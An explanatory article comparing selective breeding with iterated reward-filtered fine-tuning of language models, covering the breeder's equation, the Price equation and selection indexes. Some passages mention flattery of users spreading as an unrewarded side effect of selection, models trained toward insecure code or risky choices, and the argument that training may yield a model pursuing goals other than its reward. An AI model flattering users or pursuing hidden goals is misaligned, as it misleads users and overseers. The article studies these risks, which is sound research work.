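# Lessons from animal and plant breeding for iterated reward-filtered model training

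## How breeders select and how models are trained on filtered outputs

Selective breeding is the practice of choosing which animals or plants become parents in each generation, to change a population in a direction the breeder wants. *Advancements in Animal Breeding*, a historical review, traces its modern pattern to the English farmer Robert Bakewell (1726–1795). In 1918 the statistician R. A. Fisher provided a mathematical basis by showing that many genes, each with a small effect and each obeying Mendel's rules, would together produce smooth variation in a trait such as height. Breeders of livestock and crops have since worked from that theory and kept records to compare with it.

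Iterated reward filtering, which most practitioners call rejection-sampling fine-tuning, is a method of training large language models that resembles selective breeding. The model writes many answers to each of a large set of prompts, an automatic scorer rates them, and the developers train the model on the best ones. The updated model then writes the next batch. Breeders and developers both select repeatedly from a varied pool by a score, so the breeding record may hold lessons for training. How far those lessons apply depends on the details of each cycle.

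### One turn of the breeding cycle

A trait is any measurable property of an animal or plant, such as milk yield, egg weight or ground cover in a pasture, whether or not anyone selects on it. The cycle begins with measuring traits, but a cow may milk well because of her genes or her feed, and only genes pass to her calves. *Reinventing quantitative genetics for plant breeding* (Bernardo, 2020) recounts how Fisher split the influences on a trait into a transmissible part, which consists of the effects of single gene variants that a parent passes on, and a non-transmissible part. The non-transmissible part includes the environment and the effects of particular pairings of variants, which break up when a parent passes on half its genes.

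An individual's breeding value is the part of its merit that it passes on, on average, to its offspring. *The trend of breeding value research in animal science* uses Falconer and Mackay's textbook definition, under which a breeder judges an animal by the average of its offspring. *Improving selection decisions with mating information by accounting for Mendelian sampling variances* builds on the rule that offspring have an expected breeding value halfway between those of their parents. A bull with a breeding value 200 kg of milk above average, mated to average cows, should therefore sire daughters about 100 kg above average. Full siblings vary around the midpoint between their parents because each inherits a different sample of the parents' genes.

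Heritability is the share of the visible variation in a trait that is due to differences in breeding value. It is written h² = V_A / V_P, where V_A is the variance of breeding values and V_P is the total variance a breeder can measure. Hill (2010), in *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation*, calls it "widely misunderstood". One common mistake is to treat it as a fixed property of the trait, when it depends on the population and its conditions. If every cow is given identical feed, the heritability of milk yield rises even though no gene has changed. Bernardo illustrates heritability with Francis Galton's nineteenth-century data on human height, in which parents who averaged 9 cm above the population mean would have children who averaged about 6 cm above it. The children would keep two thirds of their parents' advantage, and the breeder's equation uses the same kind of proportion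 to predict how far one round of selection will move a trait.

The second step is to estimate breeding values, which nobody can observe directly. The usual tool is best linear unbiased prediction (BLUP), which fits one statistical model to all the records, accounts for differences such as year and location, and uses relatives' records to help estimate each animal's breeding value. Since the 2000s breeders have also used DNA data. *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* describes how a model fitted to dense genetic markers can distinguish between young bulls from the same family before any of them has a milking daughter. When several traits matter, the breeder combines the estimates into a weighted sum called a selection index. *Stochastic simulations to optimize genomic selection for laying hens*, for instance, combines six estimated breeding values with weights between 0.06 and 0.28.

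In each breeding cycle, breeders choose parents, mate them and measure the offspring, which can be slow. *Implementation of Genomic Prediction in Lolium perenne (L.) Breeding Populations* describes the cycle for perennial ryegrass, a pasture grass. The breeders let 400 to 600 plants from four to six families cross with one another, then select the roughly 100 mother plants that yield the most seed. They sow each mother's offspring in four replicate plots and follow them for three growing seasons, cutting and weighing the grass seven times a year in the first two. They then use the results to choose three to six families to found the next generation.

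Ryegrass suits the comparison with model training because its breeders put the same population through repeated cycles of selection. Bernardo notes that maize and wheat breeders usually cross two inbred lines instead, derive new lines from the cross and pick the best of them. The textbook cycle describes forage crops and long-term selection experiments better than it describes most cereal breeding.

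### One turn of reward filtering

A language model generates text by drawing one word or word fragment after another from a set of probabilities, so the same prompt can give different answers. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on chosen example answers, adjusting its weights to make similar answers more probable. A reward model is a second model that scores outputs in place of a human judge. Developers usually train it on people's choices between pairs of answers. For mathematics or code they can often replace it with a mechanical check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

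Lambert (2026) describes how to train a model on filtered outputs in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The developer picks a set of prompts and samples several answers to each from the current model. Successful implementations have used 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt, at a temperature (the setting that controls how varied the answers are) of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. The reward model scores every answer in this candidate pool, and the developer chooses a rule for which to keep. In Lambert's example, with five prompts and four answers each, keeping the best answer to each prompt gives a set with a mean score of 0.76, including one answer that scored only 0.6. Keeping the five best answers overall raises the mean to 0.78, but that set has two answers to the third prompt and none to the fifth. The developer then applies ordinary fine-tuning on the kept answers and repeats the process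 with the updated model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the whole loop as a short program, with 16 samples per prompt and a minimum score that even the best answer has to clear.

The term "rejection sampling" comes from statistics, where it means drawing from a distribution that is easy to sample and discarding the draws that fail a test. In best-of-n sampling, a related method, the system scores several answers and returns the best one to the user without updating the model's weights, much as someone might buy the best animal at a market and not breed from it.

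Online reinforcement learning (RL) also samples, scores and updates, but it updates continually. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) compares filtering with PPO, then the standard RL algorithm, and describes them as differing in breadth and depth. Filtering samples many answers per prompt, while PPO samples only one. But PPO draws each sample from the most recently updated model, while filtering collects its whole dataset from one fixed model before training starts. Newer RL algorithms also sample many answers per prompt. *HY-Embodied-0.5* (2026), a report on a vision-language model for robots, describes RL that samples 16 answers per prompt and compares each answer's score with the group's mean. This training makes answers that score below the mean less likely, whereas filtering only removes rejected answers from the data.

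Touvron and colleagues thought filtering and online RL differed less once they repeated the filtering over several rounds. Results from online RL are therefore relevant to filtering too, though the effects may differ in size.

### From Llama 2 to the pipelines of 2026

Early systems such as OpenAI's WebGPT, which answered questions by browsing the web, sampled many answers and ranked them with a reward model. For Llama 2, Touvron and colleagues went further by training on the highest-scoring answers, producing successive chat models numbered V1 to V5. In each round, they sampled answers from the latest 70-billion-parameter model and scored them with their best reward models at the time, using separate ones for helpfulness and safety. Up to V4, they relied on filtering alone. After that, they ran PPO on the filtered model before sampling again.

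By 2025 many developers had moved the filtering step to between stages of RL. The best-known case, which Lambert describes, is DeepSeek R1. Its developers ran RL on reasoning problems until progress levelled off, filtered that model's outputs, and fine-tuned on about 800,000 samples, some three quarters of them reasoning problems. *GLM-4.5* (2025) describes a similar loop for agentic tasks. When RL reached a plateau or a set number of steps, the developers replaced the original fine-tuning data with the RL-trained model's responses, trained a better starting model on them, and resumed RL on harder tasks.

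The gains per round are real but mostly small. In the *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025), a round of filtering followed by a second phase of RL raised a vision-language model's average on mathematical benchmarks from 60.37 to 62.24, though some of that gain may come from the extra RL. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *EvolveSearch*, compared filtering more directly with RL alone. They trained a model to answer questions by searching the web, sampled 16 attempts per question, and kept attempts that scored at least 0.7, preferring those with the most search calls. Over three rounds, accuracy on familiar kinds of question rose from 74.2% to 75.1% and then 76.2%. A version trained by RL alone on the same questions rose from 74.5% to 74.9%, then fell to 73.8%. On unfamiliar datasets, the two versions ended only half a point apart.

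In 2026, on-policy distillation competes with filtering as a training method. A student model writes an answer and a teacher model grades it word by word. Lambert describes the technique as a popular way to merge several specialist models into one, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports replacing an entire stage of mixed RL with it. Filtering is still used to make training data. *GLM-5* (2026) uses both methods, with rejection sampling to build its fine-tuning set and distillation at the end to recover skills lost during training. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) attributes essentially all of its gains to the scale, diversity and checkability of its synthesised data and training environments, and none to new algorithms. AI agents that train other models also use filtering. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), the agents changed strategy most often by changing the source of their training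 data, for example by switching to filtered, self-generated answers. One agent put a small model through three rounds of filtering on school mathematics, and the model's score peaked at 68.0% and ended at 65.4%.

### What corresponds to what

| Breeding | Reward filtering | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate animal or plant | One sampled answer | Close |
| Selection index | Combined reward | Close |
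| Parent | Kept answer | Approximate |
| Offspring | Answers in the next round | Approximate |
| Breed or line | The model | Approximate |

The two close entries concern selection, and the approximate ones concern inheritance. A breeder can name a calf's two parents, but an answer in round two has no particular parents in round one, because fine-tuning uses all the kept answers to update a single set of weights. Each new answer inherits from the whole pool. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) proves an idealised version of this, in which a model trained to predict filtered text ends up reproducing the filtered distribution if it is flexible enough to represent it.

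Developers want better answers to new prompts, but a kept answer may have scored well for reasons that do not transfer, such as a lucky guess. Later answers may therefore fall back towards the mean, as Galton saw, although that theorem, taken at face value, would mean perfect inheritance. The nearest thing to an answer's breeding value is the improvement that training on it brings to later answers. Some filters already make a rough allowance for luck. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) draws four attempts per question and favours questions on which the retained attempts agree, to guard against lucky guesses. Breeders do something similar when they consult the records of an animal's relatives.

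Sometimes the model being trained is not descended from the model that wrote the training data. In *Marathoner* (2026), Kimi K3 wrote the candidates, and a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, trained on the 40,820 that passed every test. Zhang and colleagues sample from the latest model but fine-tune the same original base model in each round, so the data accumulate while the weights start afresh. Breeders have no equivalent, because they cannot teach the founding stock what its descendants can do.

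In the last row, a breed is a collection of distinct individuals, while a model is one object. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) addresses this difference by treating every possible pair of prompt and answer as a member of the population, with the model's probabilities as the frequencies. A trait is then any property that can be scored on such a pair, such as flattery of the user, and its level in the model is the average score weighted by those probabilities. Training changes the frequencies, as selection does in a herd. On this reading, the breed corresponds to the model's whole distribution of answers, and the weights only store that distribution.

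### What breeders have measured that model developers mostly have not

Llama 2 went through five versions and EvolveSearch through three rounds. *Genetic parameters and pedigree–based selective breeding outcomes for productivity traits* covers up to 13 generations of black soldier flies, which are farmed for feed, and Hill draws on experiments that had reached generation 50. An effect that takes ten rounds to appear has probably not shown up yet in published training runs.

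Breeders also try to measure how much of a change is due to selection. In the laboratory they keep a control line, which has the same founding stock, housing and feed as the selected line, but they pick its parents at random. If both lines change, something other than selection is the cause. Commercial herds rarely have a control line, so breeders estimate the effect of selection statistically. Hill shows the milk yield of US Holstein cows since 1957, when the average was 5,859 kg, and divides the rise into a change in mean breeding value and a remainder that he assigns to the environment. Model developers could run a similar control at little expense. Lambert pairs each reward-filtered run in his teaching code with one that keeps answers at random, and warns that if the filtered run does no better, the scores or the samples are giving no useful signal.

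Selection can also change traits that nobody selected for. Darwin wrote that a person who keeps selecting one peculiarity will "almost certainly modify unintentionally other parts of the structure", a line that Soubki and colleagues quote at the head of their paper. Breeders have had commercial reasons to check for such changes, since a hen that lays more eggs may be no more valuable if the shells are weaker. The fly programme recorded seven traits. Reports on trained models consist largely of benchmark scores, which cover what the developers were trying to improve. Touvron and colleagues did find, through qualitative analysis, that their third version had become worse at writing poems that rhyme, and they responded by returning the best answers from all earlier rounds to the training set.

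## How far one round of selection moves a trait

Breeders can estimate how much the next generation will change before they select its parents. They use the breeder's equation, which multiplies how far the chosen parents stand above the rest by the share of that advantage their offspring inherit. *Short-term Changes in the Mean*, a textbook chapter on the equation, finds elements of it in Karl Pearson's work of 1903 and credits Jay Lush, an American animal breeder, with popularising it in 1937. The same calculation works for a developer who filters a model's answers, and one researcher used a version of it in 2026 to forecast how a model's behaviour would change.

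### The breeder's equation

The selection differential, S, is the mean of the animals a breeder keeps minus the mean of all the candidates. Suppose that offspring resemble their parents along a straight line, so that parents who average z in a herd with mean μ have offspring who average μ + h²(z − μ), where h² is the heritability. Across all the selected parents, z − μ averages S. The offspring therefore exceed the old mean by h²S, and the response to one round of selection, R, is

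R = h²S

In one of the chapter's examples, a population has a mean of 30 and a heritability of 0.3, and the breeder picks five parents with values of 45, 40, 35, 33 and 32. They average 37, so S is 7 and the expected response is 2.1. But if those parents leave 1, 2, 3, 5 and 5 offspring respectively, their average weighted by offspring is only 34.7, and the expected response falls to 1.41. Likewise, a developer calculating the mean score of the kept answers should weight each answer by the number of times the model trains on it.

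The derivation assumes that the line relating offspring to parents is straight. If it bends, as it can when one gene has a large effect, the offspring of parents at 20 and 40 may have a different average from the offspring of two parents at 30, even though S is the same. The derivation also assumes that the mean would not change without selection. According to the chapter, the equation is reasonably dependable for a single generation starting from an unselected population, but much less so after several, because selection changes the variances used in it.

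### Intensity, accuracy and the best of n answers

The selection differential, S, depends on how strictly the breeder selects and how much the animals vary. For a normally distributed trait, keeping the top 25% gives an S of 1.27 standard deviations, and keeping the top 5% gives 2.06. A lenient breeder with a highly varied herd can have a larger S, in kilograms of milk, than a strict breeder with a more uniform one. Dividing S by the trait's standard deviation, σ_P, removes the effect of variation and gives the selection intensity, i.

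Substituting iσ_P for S gives R = h²iσ_P. Since h² = σ_A²/σ_P², where σ_A is the standard deviation of breeding values, this becomes R = i × h × σ_A. The middle term, h, is the correlation between an animal's own measurement and its breeding value, which breeders call the accuracy. The general form is

R = intensity × accuracy × standard deviation of breeding values

This form applies to selection on any score, including a relative's. For example, a breeder who chooses each bull by the milk yield of one full sister selects with an accuracy of h/2.

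In best-of-n filtering, the number of answers per prompt sets the selection intensity. The table shows how far the highest-scoring of n answers lies above the mean, in standard deviations of quality, assuming quality is normally distributed. It gives results first for a perfect scorer and then for one whose scores correlate with quality at 0.5.

| Answers per prompt | Gain with accuracy 1 | Gain with accuracy 0.5 |
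|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.88 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.17 |

Going from 4 answers to 64 takes sixteen times as much sampling and a little more than doubles the gain. Improving the scorer looks more effective. Raising its accuracy from 0.5 to 0.6 with 16 answers helps about as much as going from 16 answers to 36, and a scorer with an accuracy of 0.5 would need roughly 3,000 answers to match a perfect scorer choosing from 16. The bottom row is the least certain because it assumes that a reward model is as reliable among its few highest-scoring answers as it is in the middle of the pool. The table also covers only the kept answers. It doesn't show how much of their advantage the retrained model keeps on new prompts, which corresponds to heritability.

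When measurements are limited, a breeder often has to trade accuracy against intensity. In another of the chapter's examples, a breeder can make 500 measurements and has to keep 50 parents. Measuring 500 animals once each lets the breeder keep only the top 10%, an intensity of 1.75. Measuring 100 animals five times each is more accurate, but the breeder then has to keep half of them, and the intensity drops to 0.79. If two measurements of the same animal correlate at only 0.2, averaging five raises the accuracy by two thirds, but the response is still about a quarter lower than with single measurements. A developer with a noisy scorer faces the same choice between scoring many answers once and scoring fewer answers several times.

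Some ways of making selection more accurate take almost no extra work. Maize breeders once gained very little by picking the highest-yielding plants in a field, because differences in soil hid differences in genes. In 1961 C. O. Gardner divided the field into blocks, picked the best plants within each block, and gained about 4% a year. A developer who keeps the best answer to each prompt, instead of the best answers overall, makes the same correction for prompts of unequal difficulty. By the chapter's formula, if differences between prompts made up half the variance in scores, selecting within prompts would give about 41% more response at the same intensity. This assumes that those differences come from the prompts and not from the quality of the answers. If a developer keeps the best answers overall, their higher mean score may partly reflect easier prompts.

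### How filtering changes the model's probabilities

The gains above are averages, but filtering also gives every answer the model could write a new probability. Anil, Haque and colleagues (2025) use these new probabilities in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* to prove that filtering is a form of reward maximisation. They work mainly on image and molecule generators, but the proof does not depend on the type of model, and they note that special cases were already known for language models.

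Suppose the model writes answer x with probability p(x), and the filter keeps x with probability a(x). Among the kept answers, x has a probability proportional to p(x)a(x). Developers who use RL often instead maximise the average reward minus a penalty, α times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new distribution has moved from the original. The solution gives x a probability proportional to p(x)exp(r(x)/α), where r(x) is the reward. The two expressions match if r(x) = α log a(x). Filtering therefore also maximises a reward under a penalty for moving away from the original model, but that reward is α times the logarithm of an answer's chance of being kept, which is a transformed version of the developer's score.

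In best-of-n filtering, an answer survives only if the other n − 1 all score lower. If F is the share of the model's answers that score below it, it survives with probability Fⁿ⁻¹, and the reshaped reward is proportional to (n − 1) log F. (The paper prints n log F for this case, but its general formula gives n − 1.) A model that learned to reproduce the distribution of kept answers exactly would multiply each answer's probability by nFⁿ⁻¹. With 16 answers per prompt, the best answers become 16 times as likely and those at the 90th percentile about 3.3 times as likely. Answers below roughly the 83rd percentile become less likely, and the median answer's probability falls by a factor of about 2,000.

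This calculation uses only the ranking of answers, so an answer that wins narrowly gets the same boost as one that wins by a wide margin. A developer who wanted to maximise the original reward exactly could instead keep each answer with probability exp((r − r_max)/α), where r_max is the highest possible reward. But with the small values of α common in practice, this discards nearly every answer, so developers usually keep a fixed number.

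### The Price equation

The breeder's equation uses assumptions about inheritance to predict a change. The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, divides up a change that has already happened, without such assumptions. Soubki and colleagues derive it for any training step that changes a model's output probabilities.

Take every pair of prompt and answer, and let P be its probability before the update and P′ its probability afterwards. The ratio ω = P′/P records how much more or less likely the pair has become. Because the probabilities add up to one both before and after, ω averages exactly one under the old model. Let s be the pair's score on some trait before the update and s′ its score afterwards. The trait's level in the old model is the average score, E[s]. Its level in the new model is E[ωs′], still averaging over the old model's answers but counting each one ω times.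 Subtract one from the other, then add and subtract E[ωs]:

ΔT = E[ωs′] − E[s] = (E[ωs] − E[s]) + E[ω(s′ − s)]

Since ω averages one, the expression in brackets equals E[ωs] − E[ω]E[s], which is the definition of a covariance. So

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ωΔs]

The first part, the selection term, is positive when the update favours answers that have more of the trait. Suppose 20% of a model's answers flatter the user, and an update makes each of those answers 1.5 times as likely. The covariance is 0.2 × 1.5 − 0.2 = 0.1, and flattery rises to 30% of answers, whether or not anyone rewarded it.

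The second part, the transmission term, covers changes in the scores. If the scoring rule is fixed, a flattering answer gets the same score whichever version of the model wrote it, so the term is zero. The term becomes non-zero if the developer measures the trait by the reward model's score and replaces the reward model between rounds. It can also become non-zero if the trait is a pattern of activity inside the network, because training may change how the network represents it.

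In a herd, the selection term is S itself, the covariance between an animal's trait and its relative number of offspring. The transmission term is the offspring's shortfall from their parents. In the example with five equally fertile parents, selection contributes +7 and transmission −4.9, for a response of 2.1. When the population consists of a model's answers, imperfect inheritance appears in ω instead of the transmission term, because fine-tuning changes the answers' probabilities somewhat differently from what the filter specifies. Heritability then corresponds to the trait's covariance with the actual changes divided by its covariance with the specified changes.

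The equation is exact because it is an identity. It holds for any update, whether good, disastrous or random, so when Soubki and colleagues checked it on trained models, any mismatch had to come from sampling error or an unmeasured transmission term. But nobody can calculate ω until the new model exists. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, calls the equation's forms "simply notational descriptions for change", and *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) treats the split as accounting, not as an independent law of evolution. A forecast needs a further assumption about what ω will be and how it will change from one round to the next. The breeder's equation supplies one by assuming a linear relationship with a known slope. Soubki and colleagues leave the equivalent for language models to future work.

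Splitting a change into parts can still give warning of a problem. *PRICE-RL*, an algorithm for designing biological sequences, splits each update into a part that reweights sequences the model already produces and a part that moves the model into new regions. It calls the second part transmission, a looser use of the term than the one above. When a deliberately weak proxy stood in for the true reward, an alarm based on the balance between the two parts went off in all 16 runs, on average 18.6 rounds before one based on a conventional measure. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents another decomposition, meant to measure which training pressures make a trait more common.

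### Forecasting a model's values from the first round

In 2026 one researcher tried to forecast a series of filtering rounds from measurements made in the first. The work was part of what the researcher calls value dynamics, the study of how a model's values change when AI systems generate and select its training data. The researcher fine-tuned each of two small open models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, to have a known value, either a taste for risky gambles or a tendency to write insecure code, and then put it through repeated filtering.

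In each round, the model wrote six answers to every prompt. A judge compared each answer with an alternative and kept the two it most preferred, and the model trained on those. The author then measured the value again on prompts the model had not trained on. For gambling, the measure was the share of answers that chose the risky option. For code, the trained model described its own coding habits, and the original model scored how insecure the described habits were, from 0 to 1. Across experiments, the author varied the judge and the sources of the candidate answers and the alternatives.

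The forecast predicted the gap between the kept answers and the whole pool by multiplying spread by agreement. Spread is the standard deviation of the value among the six answers to a prompt, and agreement is the correlation between the judge's preferences and the value. Across 367 rounds, the product of the two accounted for 80% of the variance in the actual gap.

The rule is the breeder's equation without the selection intensity. If the judge's preferences are roughly normally distributed, keeping two answers of six gives an intensity of about 0.95, so leaving it out makes little difference here. It would matter a great deal if a developer kept only the best of 16, where the intensity is 1.77.

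The rule for predicting the next model assumes that its value will move all the way to the mean of the kept answers, which amounts to a heritability of one. Over 340 rounds, its average error in predicting the next measured value was 0.081, against 0.128 for a forecast of no change. The advantage was modest because the value moved very little in many rounds. Over whole runs, the advantage was much larger. When the rule was applied repeatedly, with spread and agreement held at their first-round values, its error in predicting the final value was 0.118, against 0.431 for no change. Its error grew only from 0.100 one round ahead to 0.130 four rounds ahead. However, a no-change forecast is easy to beat when a model is under steady selection, and a forecast that extended the trend of the first round or two would have been a harder test.

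The simulations also included random error in measuring the value, in the judge's choices and in the training. The final values of the simulated runs then varied about as much as those of the real runs, with standard deviations of 0.387 and 0.370 respectively. About 89% of the real final values fell inside bands designed to hold 80%, so the bands were a little too wide.

If spread and agreement drive the change, altering either should redirect a run. In one case, the model's answers had become so alike that the value stopped changing, although the judge still had a preference. Adding answers from the original model restored the spread, and the value began to change again. In another, a model's preference for risk had risen nearly to the top of the scale. Replacing the judge with a rule that always preferred the less risky answer set agreement to −1 and reversed the trend. Each intervention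 was tested in a single experiment, so the results show that it can work but not how reliably.

Most of the remaining error came from drift in the agreement, the correlation between a judge's preferences and a value. The agreement depends on which answers are being judged, and each round of training changes those answers. In one set of runs that differed only in their random seed, the drift raised some values and lowered others, which nobody could have forecast by assuming a fixed agreement. The runs were short, the models had 4 and 7 billion parameters, and the measurements covered only two values, one of them through the model's description of itself. Larger models, longer runs and online RL remain untested.

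### Whether fine-tuning is a kind of selective breeding

Writers on AI safety often compare training with evolution. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that natural selection shaped people to reproduce, yet people use contraception, so training on a reward may also produce a model that pursues something other than that reward. One reply is that fine-tuning is closer to selective breeding, which has produced dogs that rarely attack people. This reply depends on the trainer choosing what to select for, the model inheriting what the trainer keeps, and each round producing new variation.

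Developers set the selection criterion by choosing the prompts, the reward model and the rule for keeping answers, much as a breeder chooses the kennel and the dogs. But other factors may also affect the result. In the example of the five parents, low fertility among the best undid a third of the breeder's selection. Frank more generally distinguishes a type's performance from its actual growth, which other constraints can limit. Dog breeders also selected for behaviour in the settings where they kept dogs. Success in those settings, or on a set of training prompts, is weaker evidence of behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

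Inheritance is also fairly faithful, at least in the value dynamics runs, where the next model usually landed near the mean of the kept answers. The closest biological parallel may be a crop that breeders clone. A cloned plant passes on all its genes in their existing combinations, just as a model trains on the whole of a kept answer. According to *Short-term Changes in the Mean*, one round of selection moves a clonal population at least as far as a sexual one with the same variances.

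Cloning produces little new variation, and this is where model training least resembles ordinary breeding. Sexual reproduction reshuffles genes in every generation. A model also writes new answers in every round, but it draws them from a distribution that earlier filtering may have narrowed. The stuck run recovered only when the author brought in answers from outside.

Gradient descent is more targeted than mutation, which is a common objection to comparing model training with breeding. Mutations arise without regard to what the breeder wants, so the breeder has to wait for a useful one. Gradient descent computes, for every weight, which direction makes the training answers more likely. It should therefore be much better at removing a particular fault, and it can teach a network ideas, such as human welfare, that no genome encodes. In reward filtering, though, gradient descent only trains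 the model to copy the answers that were selected. A candidate's score can't influence how the model generates it, so the search for better answers still relies on chance. The objection is stronger for online RL, where the scores enter the gradient directly.

The Price equation answers part of the objection, because it holds for targeted and untargeted updates alike. Frank also shows that a gradient step and a round of selection can have the same mathematical form. In a varied population, the selection term equals the variance of a trait multiplied by the slope of fitness on that trait, and the slope becomes a gradient as the population bunches more tightly around its mean. In a herd, the multiplier is the variation present, so selection cannot move the herd in a direction with no variation. Plain gradient descent treats every direction in the space of weights alike. The shared form does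 not determine how fast a model will change or which other behaviours will change with it.

Targeting does not remove the need for variation either. In a toy model, a single weight sets the probability p of a rewarded behaviour through an S-shaped logistic curve. A small gradient step then raises p in proportion to p²(1 − p)², so the increase is about 640 times smaller when the model shows the behaviour 1% of the time than when it shows it 50% of the time. A breeder selecting on a yes-or-no trait has a milder version of the same problem, because the variance of such a trait, p(1 − p), is about 25 times smaller at 1% than at 50%.

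## How breeders combine several traits in one score

The breeder's equation deals with one trait, but most breeders want to improve several. A dairy farmer wants cows that give plenty of milk and still get pregnant, and a pig farmer wants pigs that grow fast without getting fat. When such traits conflict, the breeder needs a rule for deciding which animals are best overall. A developer who scores answers for both helpfulness and safety needs a similar rule. The standard rule in breeding is the selection index, a weighted sum of trait values. H. Fairfield Smith introduced it for plants in 1936, and Hazel's *The genetic basis for constructing selection indexes* (1943) extended it to livestock.

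### From a breeding goal to an index

Smith and Hazel separated what the breeder wants from what the breeder can measure. The breeder wants better breeding values, so the breeding goal, H, is a weighted sum of them:

H = a₁g₁ + a₂g₂ + …

Here g₁ is an animal's breeding value for the first trait, and a₁ is the worth of improving that trait by one unit. *Evaluating the effectiveness of selection indices and their genomic prediction*, which deals with rice, defines this worth as the extra profit from a one-unit improvement while the other traits stay fixed. To estimate H, the breeder combines measurements, x, in an index, I:

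I = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

The best index weights are those that make I correlate as closely as possible with H. In matrix notation, they are

b = P⁻¹Ga

The list a contains the goal weights, and b contains the index weights. P contains the variances of the measurements and the covariances between them. G contains the covariances between the measurements and the breeding values. If the goal and the index include the same traits, the diagonal of G gives the variance of each trait's breeding values, and the other entries give the covariances between the breeding values of different traits. Dividing one of those covariances by the standard deviations of both traits' breeding values gives the genetic correlation, which is the correlation between the two traits' breeding values. The phenotypic correlation is the correlation between their measurements.

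The formula for b follows from the breeder's equation. With selection intensity i, the goal rises by i × bᵀGa/σ_I, where bᵀ is b written as a row and σ_I = √(bᵀPb) is the standard deviation of the index. This gain is largest when b = P⁻¹Ga or any positive multiple of it. Ga contains the covariance of each measurement with the goal, and multiplying by P⁻¹ avoids counting the same information twice when measurements overlap. The calculation is a multiple regression that predicts the goal from the measurements. To find the change in a single trait, the breeder replaces Ga in the gain formula with that trait's column of G.

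According to Hazel, a breeder building an index needs the economic value, standard deviation and heritability of every trait, plus the phenotypic and genetic correlations between every pair. That is eight numbers for two traits and 48 for six. The genetic correlations are usually the hardest to estimate, because they require records on many related animals. A model developer would have a similar difficulty. They could measure how two scores correlate across answers from one candidate pool, but they would need training runs to find out how training on one score changes the other.

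### A worked example with yield and fertility

Suppose a breeder wants to improve yield, with a heritability of 0.30, and fertility, with a heritability of 0.05. Both measurements have a variance of 1, so every change below is in standard deviations of the measured trait. The phenotypic correlation is −0.1 and the genetic correlation is −0.4. The covariance between the breeding values is therefore −0.4 × √(0.30 × 0.05) = −0.049, and the matrices, written row by row, are

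P = [1, −0.1; −0.1, 1] and G = [0.30, −0.049; −0.049, 0.05]

If the breeder values one unit of yield and one unit of fertility equally, a = (1, 1). Then Ga = (0.251, 0.001), and multiplying by P⁻¹ gives b = (0.254, 0.026). The best index still puts almost ten times as much weight on measured yield as on measured fertility. A cow's fertility record depends mostly on luck and management, so it is a poor guide to her breeding value.

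The table shows the results of giving fertility other goal weights while keeping the weight on yield at 1. The changes are for one round of selection at an intensity of 1, which means keeping about the top 38%.

| Goal weight on fertility | Index weight on yield | Index weight on fertility | Change in yield | Change in fertility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.298 | −0.019 | +0.301 | −0.052 |
| 1 | 0.254 | 0.026 | +0.296 | −0.044 |
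| 2 | 0.209 | 0.072 | +0.276 | −0.031 |
| 3.5 | 0.143 | 0.140 | +0.189 | 0.000 |
| 5 | 0.076 | 0.209 | +0.058 | +0.031 |

When yield and fertility have equal goal weights, fertility still falls almost as fast as when the breeder gives it no value. Yield responds to selection much more readily, so the total rises most when the breeder gains yield and accepts some loss of fertility. Keeping fertility constant requires giving it a goal weight of about 3.5, which reduces the progress in yield by more than a third. These numbers are only illustrative, but dairy cows' fertility did decline while breeders selected for milk.

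In the top row, the index weight on fertility is slightly negative, even though the breeder places no value on fertility, because a low fertility record is weak evidence of good genes for yield.

In the row that keeps fertility constant, the two index weights are nearly equal. So a breeder who adds the two measurements together selects as if fertility mattered 3.5 times as much as yield. If the two traits matter equally, that breeder loses about 26% of the possible gain in H.

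A trait can move in the wrong direction even when the score penalizes it, if it is genetically correlated with a trait the score rewards. *Genetic change of multiple traits* (van der Werf, 2005) gives an example in cattle, where weaning weight and feed intake have a genetic correlation of 0.5. The breeder wants heavier calves that eat less. With goal weights of 1 per kilogram of weaning weight and −4 per kilogram of daily feed, intake still rises by 0.28 kg a day per round. Intake begins to fall only when the goal weight on feed reaches about −10, and by then the gain in weaning weight has dropped from 6.68 kg to 4.29 kg.

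Goal weights and index weights coincide in one common case, when the breeder first estimates every breeding value from all the traits together, as multi-trait BLUP does. Van der Werf shows that the best weights on those estimates are the goal weights. The estimation has already allowed for heritability and correlation, so breeders can apply economic weights directly to the estimates. Scores from separate reward models have not been adjusted for either, so they are closer to raw measurements.

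### One trait at a time, minimum standards or an index

In 1942, Hazel and Jay Lush compared three ways of selecting for several traits. In tandem selection, the breeder improves one trait for a few generations and then switches to another. Under independent culling levels, the breeder sets a minimum standard for each trait and rejects any animal that fails one. In index selection, the breeder combines the traits in one score. Assuming that the traits were uncorrelated and had the same heritability, variance and economic value, Hazel and Lush concluded that index selection produces the most gain per generation and tandem selection the least.

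Suppose there are two such traits and the breeder keeps 10% of the animals. Tandem selection, which uses one trait at a time, gives an intensity of 1.75. With minimum standards, the breeder keeps the top 32% on each trait, which gives an intensity of 1.13 on each and 2.25 in total. The index gives the equivalent of 2.48, about 10% more than minimum standards and 41% more than tandem selection. Minimum standards do worse because they reject an animal that is outstanding on one trait and just below the standard on the other, but keep an animal that barely passes both. The index's result is tandem selection's multiplied by the square root of the number of traits, so its advantage rises to 73% with three traits.

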